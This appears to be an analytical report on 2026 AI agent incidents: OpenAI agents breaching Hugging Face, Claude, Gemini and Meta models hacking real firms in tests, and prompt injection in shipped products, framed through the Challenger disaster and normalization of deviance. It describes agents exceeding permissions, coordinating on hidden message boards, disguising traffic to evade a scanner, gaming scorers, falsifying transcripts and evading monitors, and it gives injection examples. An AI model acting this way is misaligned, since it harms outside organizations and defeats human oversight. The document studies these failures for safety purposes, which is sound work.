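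*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the NTSB issued 50 recommendations. The NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of them and promptly tell everyone involved in one. It also wanted new helicopter routes to provide vertical separation from approach paths. Other bodies must carry out the recommendations, and the NTSB has already objected that a bill before Congress would not fully implement those on collision alarms.

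## OpenAI's agent incidents in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or terminal. OpenAI's agents had caused smaller incidents since the spring, several of which became public only in the autumn.

Most of the evidence about who noticed what at OpenAI comes from OpenAI, whereas the NTSB could compare the records of the FAA, the airlines and the Army after the Washington collision.

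### The unauthorized GitHub post

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes trouble with a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, a point at which earlier models had given up.

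OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-breaking entries cited it. The leak seems to have done no harm, but OpenAI could not undo it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was sending and stated that it was doing so to get around the scanner.

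OpenAI suspended internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was a command to shut down every process the model could stop on its machine, which timed out and never ran. Low severity may be the right grade because the damage would have stayed on one machine, but the timeout was luck and should not count towards it.

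OpenAI noticed the problem, suspended access, made changes, tested them, and restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on 20 July. However, the new monitoring covered staff use of the model, and OpenAI deliberately left such safeguards off when it tested how well its models could hack.

### Warning signs from April to July

In the same months OpenAI was training and testing research models that it did not plan to release. It ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and many of these had no internet access. So that agents could install software, OpenAI gave them a shared package service, a store of software that it hosted itself. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August lists the ways in which agents had misused this service before the break-in:

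| Date | What agents did | Who noticed at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a file to the package service, the first known case | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported | None |
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another there, which grew into a message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported | None |
| 26 May | Used the service to reach the internet without permission | An internal team, at around this time | None that reached the people who handled the July incident |
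| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service and scanned the internal network | On-call responders, after an automatic alert about the scanning | Traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Incident responders, after another alert | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |

Much of what agents did to Hugging Face in July had happened on a smaller scale in May. On 13 May an agent searched the Hugging Face site with someone else's login token, which had become public. On 26 May other agents used six such tokens and created a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this activity to the July break-in, but agents were already using strangers' accounts on the site in May.

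The responders on 27 June had a possible innocent explanation for the agents' behavior. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, so an agent that probes a network looks as if it is doing its job. NASA's booster managers similarly blamed the burned O-rings on the leak check. But the responders had also found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network, neither of which was part of the test. They reclassified the warning by letting the test run anyway.

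In late May, a team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On-call responders had seen this too, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits this case well because it does not require anyone to have hidden anything.

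On 5 July the responders took the evidence seriously. They found signs of an administrator-level takeover, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's developer. But they treated the problem as a software flaw and did not ask why agents kept looking for flaws. NASA had similarly repaired the shuttle's tiles in 1983 without stopping the foam from falling. Testing resumed on 7 July. Within about a day agents had reached the internet again, and by that evening they had a new message board.

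There is no public evidence that anyone argued for stopping the tests before the break-in and was overruled, so none of these signs clearly counts as overridden. This lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think it didn't happen. The public learned how Thiokol's engineers were overruled because a commission questioned the participants, and nobody has published comparable testimony from OpenAI's staff.

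### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some other data. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold.

The agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution. Every model OpenAI had tried had failed on 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they inferred from published material that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the operation gained them nothing.

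Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into its own research systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), these agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. On 20 July OpenAI matched the credentials its agents had taken with those Hugging Face had lost.

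The test continued for more than a week after agents began getting out again, and OpenAI learned of the break-in partly because the victim had published it. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. The company already had software that checked the written reasoning of many of its agents for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests.

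Reading even a small sample of that reasoning would probably have revealed the message board. The experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 used the board. If there were 40,000 agents, 3% used it, and a reviewer who opened 100 transcripts at random would have had about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97^100) of opening at least one from an agent that did. The reviewer would still have had to spot the relevant lines in a very long transcript, and the chance would have been lower in the first days, when fewer agents had joined. But the calculation suggests that OpenAI missed the board mainly because nobody was reading the agents' reasoning.

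The break-in also shows that an unnoticed lapse by an AI agent can change the model, whereas an eroded O-ring does not change the next one. OpenAI trained its research model partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward when it completes a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did. In some cases agents earned the reward by exploiting a flaw in the setup. OpenAI later found that probing for such flaws had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model, and that the model had trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. In the two-factor risk calculation, the probability of the hazard was therefore rising while nobody acted.

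In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". By 26 August it was using the phrase "warning shot" and describing a failure to align its models, that is, to make them behave as their developers intend.

OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, shut down the service that ran the sandboxes for training. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Staff had reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version.

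In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In the accompanying post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". "Should have" is fair for 5 July, when the responders knew that agents had taken over a shared service. Whether it is fair for 27 June depends on how many similar alerts had proved harmless, and OpenAI has not published that number.

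### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what its agents had done. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents at 1,200. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

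In July OpenAI said that the agents broke in to get the solutions to the test, but METR later found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents' written reasoning also showed that they recognized the attack as outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

METR accepted no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice to answer questions and fill gaps in the data. OpenAI also gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning unedited. These were considerable concessions, since OpenAI had no obligation to let anyone in.

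OpenAI also set the scope of the study, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts the researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies. METR and Redwood could therefore report in detail on the agents but say almost nothing about how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings. The only account of that is OpenAI's own, which the researchers had not seen before publication and did not check.

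OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR, which unlike the NTSB needs an invitation to investigate, says in a footnote that it did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says this influenced some judgment calls in the drafting, but that it stands by its findings.

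METR and OpenAI also appear to disagree about the reliability of the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to manipulate these records, but that none affected what its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different records, but outsiders cannot check this.

METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address it, and it acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

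### The August pause and restart

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. Because it gave both reasons, we cannot tell whether the break-in alone would have led to the pause.

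Before work resumed, OpenAI required stricter isolation for models that run untrusted code and cut more of them off from the internet. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

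The new rule for serious alerts may matter most. If the staff on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders in June would have had to justify continuing the test rather than stopping it. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to show that launching was unsafe. The rule could still erode if false alarms are frequent and responders get used to clearing them within the half hour.

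OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve the monitoring's ability to detect this type of behaviour, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect a different incident.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 9 September it added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

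On the same day, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask why the company had released a model it described as "less monitorable" only weeks after its agents had evaded monitoring. He cited safety researchers, including some from the Hugging Face investigation, who had warned that technical changes in Astra could make such investigations harder. This is the closest the public record comes to an overridden warning, but the researchers were from outside OpenAI, and what its own safety staff advised is not public.

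### Incidents that surfaced months later

On 18 June, between the first sighting of the message board and the June alert, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government 12 weeks later, on 10 September, but these dates don't show when OpenAI itself found out. The failure was mainly one of detection if the company found the access only when it searched its old records after July, but one of reporting if somebody there knew in June. Digital Trends' *Wikipedia says rogue OpenAI agents attacked its platforms and hammered its servers* mentions an official investigation into a hack of an Australian government website and says that OpenAI's agents flooded a United Nations site with search requests in June.

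Blumenthal's letter also reports that researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew of this by June and took steps to cut off access. If they are right, someone at the company knew agents were coordinating on an outside site before the July tests resumed, which would make the July responders' ignorance harder to excuse. Blumenthal was relaying the researchers' findings and had not established them himself.

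On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported its findings in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). Its staff had looked for such activity after other organizations reported it. They found unapproved edits, almost all in test areas that general readers do not see. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, probably to misuse it. Agents had also tried and failed to compromise a public note-taking tool. The foundation found no sign that agents had breached its systems or used them to coordinate.

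The agents had also made millions of automated requests, which the foundation says may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its data services in May. The foundation says attributing the traffic took considerable effort. OpenAI told reporters it had not yet verified whether its agents caused the outage, according to Mint's *OpenAI bots made millions of Wikipedia requests, may have contributed to outage*.

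The May traffic would have looked like a technical nuisance to the people who run Wikipedia, since bots already accounted for 65% of their most resource-consuming traffic. They could hardly have recognized it as a warning about OpenAI's agents. OpenAI could have, but only by monitoring what its agents did to other people's websites. In October, OpenAI was still trying to establish the full scope of its agents' activity, according to Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026).

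Separately, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during hacking tests run by outside evaluators. One evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute, had deliberately allowed internet access to make its test more realistic.

### The September pause and the shelved release

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said that it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer in which agents had probed US government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had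 additional safeguards in place.

Three days later, Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

The 20 September incident happened about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run under the new controls, so the controls had not kept every agent off the internet. OpenAI did notice this lapse and stop the run, whereas in July it learned of the break-in more than a week after agents first reached the internet.

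### Does OpenAI fix problems only once they emerge?

David Robinson, a former safety employee, argued in an essay in The Atlantic that OpenAI fixes problems only once they emerge. Much of the record supports him. OpenAI introduced its monitor for long-running models after the GitHub post, and extended monitoring to hacking tests after the break-in at Hugging Face. Each time, it already had a relevant tool or could have built one, and applied it where something had just gone wrong. When it rebuilt the package service in July, it closed the route that agents had used but did not examine their behaviour.

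OpenAI describes its own method in similar terms but considers it a strength. In its July post on long-running models, it argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should give a new model to a few users, watch closely, and fix what goes wrong before more people get access. This works if the early failures are small and somebody notices them. At OpenAI they were small and staff noticed some of them, but the method failed because noticing them did not lead anyone to stop.

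The best evidence that OpenAI has changed is how differently it responded to two similar events. In late May, a team saw that agents had reached the internet without permission, and the work continued. On 20 September, one agent did much the same, apparently with less effect, and within days OpenAI had paused a large part of its work. A company that had come to accept such lapses as normal would not have done that. The pauses delayed its research, and OpenAI shelved the release in response to test results, before the public had the model.

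Public pressure may explain some of this change. By September, OpenAI had received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, requests from other states to preserve documents, and Blumenthal's letter. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own models, which kept the subject in the news. An organization that becomes cautious because outsiders are watching may relax when they stop, as NASA did when it cut its safety staff in the years after Challenger.

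Production pressure could have encouraged the quick restart in July, but there is no direct evidence that it did. OpenAI has said only that its controls before the incident balanced security against usefulness. Disaster myopia fits badly, because the warnings came every few weeks and the company had no long quiet period to forget them. Normalization of deviance fits better. Blumenthal cites an OpenAI staff member's remark to Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The remark could mean that staff had grown used to agents breaking rules, or that they were worried and nobody acted, which would point to an override instead.

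To decide between these explanations, we would need to know what the late-May team wrote down and to whom they sent it, what the on-call staff considered on 27 June, and whether anyone objected to the restart on 7 July. We would also need to know how many agent runs went without incident, because more incidents could partly reflect more use. According to a September post by OpenAI, the median researcher at the company was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents by mid-August, after only modest use at the start of the year. Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list, by 24 September, every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. The list would show how many small escapes came before the large one, but not how staff had judged them.

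## Test incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. By the next day it had found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. OpenAI and Meta reported similar cases in early August, and in September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May.

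All four developers had been working with the same contractor, Irregular. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* describes it as a Tel Aviv company, founded in 2023, that runs simulations to measure how well AI models can carry out or resist cyberattacks. In its tests, a model typically has to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's network. Developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking to learn what the model can do. Safety then depends on keeping the test network separate from the internet, but Irregular's environment had an open internet connection. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told its models they had no internet access.

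### How long each incident stayed hidden

The table includes a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government.

| Models in the test | When it happened | When the developer or tester found out | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | January | August or later | September |
| Three later Claude models (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
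| Gemini (Google) | May | Late July at the latest | 18 September |
| OpenAI models at Irregular | Not public | Late July at the latest | 4 August |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Not public | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

Most of these cases did some harm. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented one. Anthropic reported in July that the model had reached several hundred rows of the company's data, and added in September that it had also deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where 15 outside systems ran it before the site's own security checks removed it about an hour later. Meta's model altered the internal environment of the company it entered, according to a report by The Information cited in The Straits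 Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Google said that Gemini caused no harm.

Anthropic published its first three cases within a week of finding them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January case took at least seven months to find. Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered 141,006 test runs, and came across the relevant records only while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have warned it sooner.

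US congressman Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. The dates support him. Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI had learned of its own break-in partly because Hugging Face published it. Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the logs. He said Anthropic had not answered when he first asked in August.

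In Google's case, much of the delay came after discovery. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, so Google knew about the incident for at least seven weeks before confirming it, and confirmed it only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Google had informed the three companies but not the public. Its reason, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), was that its safety checks had worked as intended.

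Meta promised a full retrospective. Ball (2026) complains in a *This Week In AI Docs* headline that Meta "Spent Fifteen Words on the Website Its Model Breached".

### Whether one company's warning reached the others

The companies did not warn each other before 21 July. Casar's letter dates one of Anthropic's breaches to June, a month after Gemini got out of tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. If anyone at Google or Irregular had noticed in May, Irregular could have closed the connection before June. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's July review, and it is not public when Google first knew.

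Anthropic began its search within two days of OpenAI's announcement and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told its other clients within days. Sharing a contractor helped because Irregular could alert several competitors at once. The airlines had similarly learned from one another's accidents, but not from near misses without obvious danger.

But the news did not change every test. On 25 July, two days after Anthropic had stopped all its own hacking tests, an agent running on Mythos 5 began to act against real people in a test at AISI. AISI had left the internet open on purpose, so this was a different fault from the one at Irregular, but OpenAI's announcement on 21 July had been about what agents do when they reach the internet in hacking tests. Anthropic says it notified Irregular and the three victims on 27 July. Whether Anthropic also warned AISI is not public.

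### The causes they shared

Accounts differ on why the connection was open. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between the two companies. A source told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) that the tests had internet access to make them realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If the source is right, each side may have assumed the other was handling containment. All of these accounts imply that nobody properly checked the connection before the tests began.

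In tests of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models, an invented target company shared its name with a real business or website, so a model that searched for the target online found the real one.

Anthropic's prompt stated as a fact that there was no internet access. When the connection turned out to be open, that statement gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The open connection therefore both exposed real systems and weakened one of the few remaining barriers, the models' own caution. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase such limits as instructions, because "you should not access the internet" still applies when the connection is open by mistake.

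Monitoring of the runs was also inadequate. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. It acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

### What Anthropic paused and what it had already seen

Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second leading developer, after OpenAI, to reveal that it had paused some of its training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company stopped all hacking tests on 23 July and resumed the internal ones fairly soon. Tests by outside partners on unreleased models stayed paused for longer. Anthropic also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

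By 31 August both kinds of hacking test and most of the reinforcement learning were running again. Some high-risk training environments were still closed until staff could review them by hand, and others until improved monitoring software was ready. The new software checks an agent's actions as they happen. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now keep the internet off by default, verify this before each test and confirm that the task has a solution.

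In early April, Anthropic also judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences and began reassigning about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This was not a response to the breaches, and most teams had finished by early summer. Anthropic wrote that the work had missed evaluations. During those months, Claude models were breaking into real organizations through a contractor's test environment.

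There had been earlier signs of the behaviour. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model that had started to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating. Its reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that cheating learned in training contributed to the breaches. It deliberately trained one model on 80 flawed environments, and in simulations that model tried to break out and attack other systems.

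Anthropic had also described milder forms of reckless behaviour in the safety reports it publishes with its models. It released the models anyway, which may have been reasonable for the mild cases. In this report's terms, it had reclassified those warnings as acceptable. The company now says that the test incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of these known failures can be.

### From "operational failure" to misalignment

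In July Anthropic judged the breaches "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' training. (The harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, similarly wrote that the details of Google's case pointed to human error. If a faulty connection fully explains a breach, closing the connection solves the problem.

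In September Anthropic (2026) withdrew that judgment. It had relied on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had favoured interpretations that let them continue, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a task.

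The same habit can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested software that reads a model's reasoning after a run to look for reckless behaviour, the software missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Live monitoring did catch the incident. METR will investigate, as at OpenAI, but on broader terms. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

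### What a measured rate adds

Developers had reported individual breaches, but not how often agents in the same position behaved well. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers both for one test. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access and without the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations.

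| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

A small test can easily miss this behaviour. If GPT-5.6 Sol acts this way in 1 run out of 35, a team that tests it 20 times has about a 56% chance (0.971^20) of never seeing it. The team could then honestly report that it found no problem.

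These results do not establish that Mythos 5 is seven times as dangerous. If the two models were equally prone to misbehave, the chance that Mythos 5 accounted for nine or more of the ten would be only about 2%, but that figure assumes the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages with instructions for others, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although some agents misbehaved without that mistake.

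Anthropic's first search found breaches in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, compared with 1 in 12 at AISI. The two rates are not comparable because every AISI run had an open connection, whereas Anthropic's total covers all runs in which a model could have obtained one. To compare them, we would need to know how many of Anthropic's runs had a connection and caused no trouble, just as the Challenger engineers needed data from the flights without damage.

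AI developers can also rerun a near miss, which NASA and the banks could not do. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because a model may behave differently when the targets are real.

### Do failures in testing show that testing works?

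AISI described what it found as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". A test succeeds when it reveals a dangerous tendency before millions of people use a model. This defence is sound if the harm stays inside the test, the testers notice, and what they learn leads to changes.

AISI meets the last two conditions fairly well. Its security staff noticed data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour of the alert. It published an account a week later and is tightening its controls. However, the alert came from general security monitoring three days after the behaviour began, by which time the agents had contacted real people. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and one of the project's maintainers refused it. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases. It had accepted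 the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not review that decision quickly enough as models improved.

The defence is much weaker for Anthropic. The breaches happened in tests it regularly runs before releasing a model, yet its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It learned of the breaches months later, through a search prompted by another company's incident.

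Google's argument is the clearest example of reading a near miss as a sign of resilience. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini took the websites to be part of its test. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google said the model stopped in all three cases once it realized the companies were real, and that Google did not consider the behaviour misaligned. Gemini did better than Opus 4.7, which continued. But the test's isolation had failed, and Gemini stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems.

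Three stops are also weak evidence that Gemini would stop again. A model that stops only half the time has a 1 in 8 chance of stopping three times in a row. Someone who initially considered every stopping rate equally likely would, after three stops, still estimate a 1 in 5 chance that Gemini carries on next time (the mean of a Beta(1, 4) distribution).

In July Anthropic similarly saw grounds for "cautious optimism" because its internal research model, too, had stopped when it recognized that its target was real. Its researchers later reran the model from points in the same incident, and it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic now says that the stop "may have been a lucky outcome". Google could run the same experiment on Gemini.

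## Prompt injection, a known weakness in products on sale

Prompt injection threatens products that people already use, whereas the break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies happened while developers were testing their models. In these attacks, an AI system reads a text, such as a web page or an email, and follows instructions in it as if they came from its user. The problem has had a name since 2022, and AI companies warn customers about it. But they have also given their agents more freedom to act, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger described in December 2025 as normalization of deviance.

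### Why there is no complete fix

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a large language model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may do so.

SQL injection, an older attack on websites, looks similar. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. But a language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

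Developers can scan incoming text for attacks, label it as data, or train the model to prioritize its user's instructions. These measures reduce the number of successful attacks, but David C thinks that nobody may ever be able to rule them out. He compares the model to a deputy who can be tricked by a stranger into misusing authority. The possible damage depends on how much authority the model has, so he advises developers to limit it with ordinary software whose rules the text cannot change. He adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

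### Rehberger's argument and Willison's worry

Rehberger's essay reached many readers through Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022. Willison's post, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), has the same title as the essay and quotes its main argument. Companies know that a model will not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved, but they let its output trigger actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, so they become less careful or stop having people check. Rehberger concludes that they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

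Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline case of serious economic harm. In January 2026 he predicted a "Challenger disaster" within a year for coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) says that he too gives such agents almost complete control of his machine, and that each time nothing goes wrong he concludes it is fine.

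He also admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-making attack, and none had come. Someone who began in 2022 with no idea how likely such an attack was would, after about seven half-years without one, put the chance of one in the next year at about 20% (using a Beta(1, 8) distribution). That is well short of a confident prediction, but the estimate assumes that the future resembles the past, and agents had far less access in 2022 than in 2026.

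There had been smaller warnings. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a running collection of Willison's posts, describes an attack on Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. Cline used an AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. The researcher Adnan Khan found that a malicious report could hijack this agent and eventually expose the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. Khan told the company privately, but it did not act promptly, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version of the program. The altered version only installed another AI assistant. Cline's users escaped worse harm because the attacker chose not to do more, which was luck, like the position of the sun in Dillon and Tinsley's spacecraft case.

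### What vendors warn about and what they sell

In their own warnings, the companies acknowledge that the problem remains, which contradicts part of Rehberger's charge. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) states that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and that the agent "expands the security threat surface".

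OpenAI had trained an AI attacker to look for weaknesses in the browser before criminals found them. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. In response, OpenAI retrained the model and strengthened the safeguards around it. It also advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, review each confirmation request, and avoid broad instructions.

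In June 2026 OpenAI began offering personal accounts a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, which limits the outgoing connections an attacker could use to steal data. Willison approved of it because ordinary software enforces the limits, but he noted that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings are not robust against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was not meant for everyone because it makes the product less useful. OpenAI therefore knew how to reduce the risk further and left the choice to its users.

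Anthropic widened what its coding agent, Claude Code, can do without the user's approval. By default the agent used to ask the user to approve actions such as running a command. In March 2026 Anthropic added an optional "auto mode", in which a classifier, a second AI model, approves or blocks each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the mode became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August. On 22 October the company said it would do the same in most of its Claude apps the following week.

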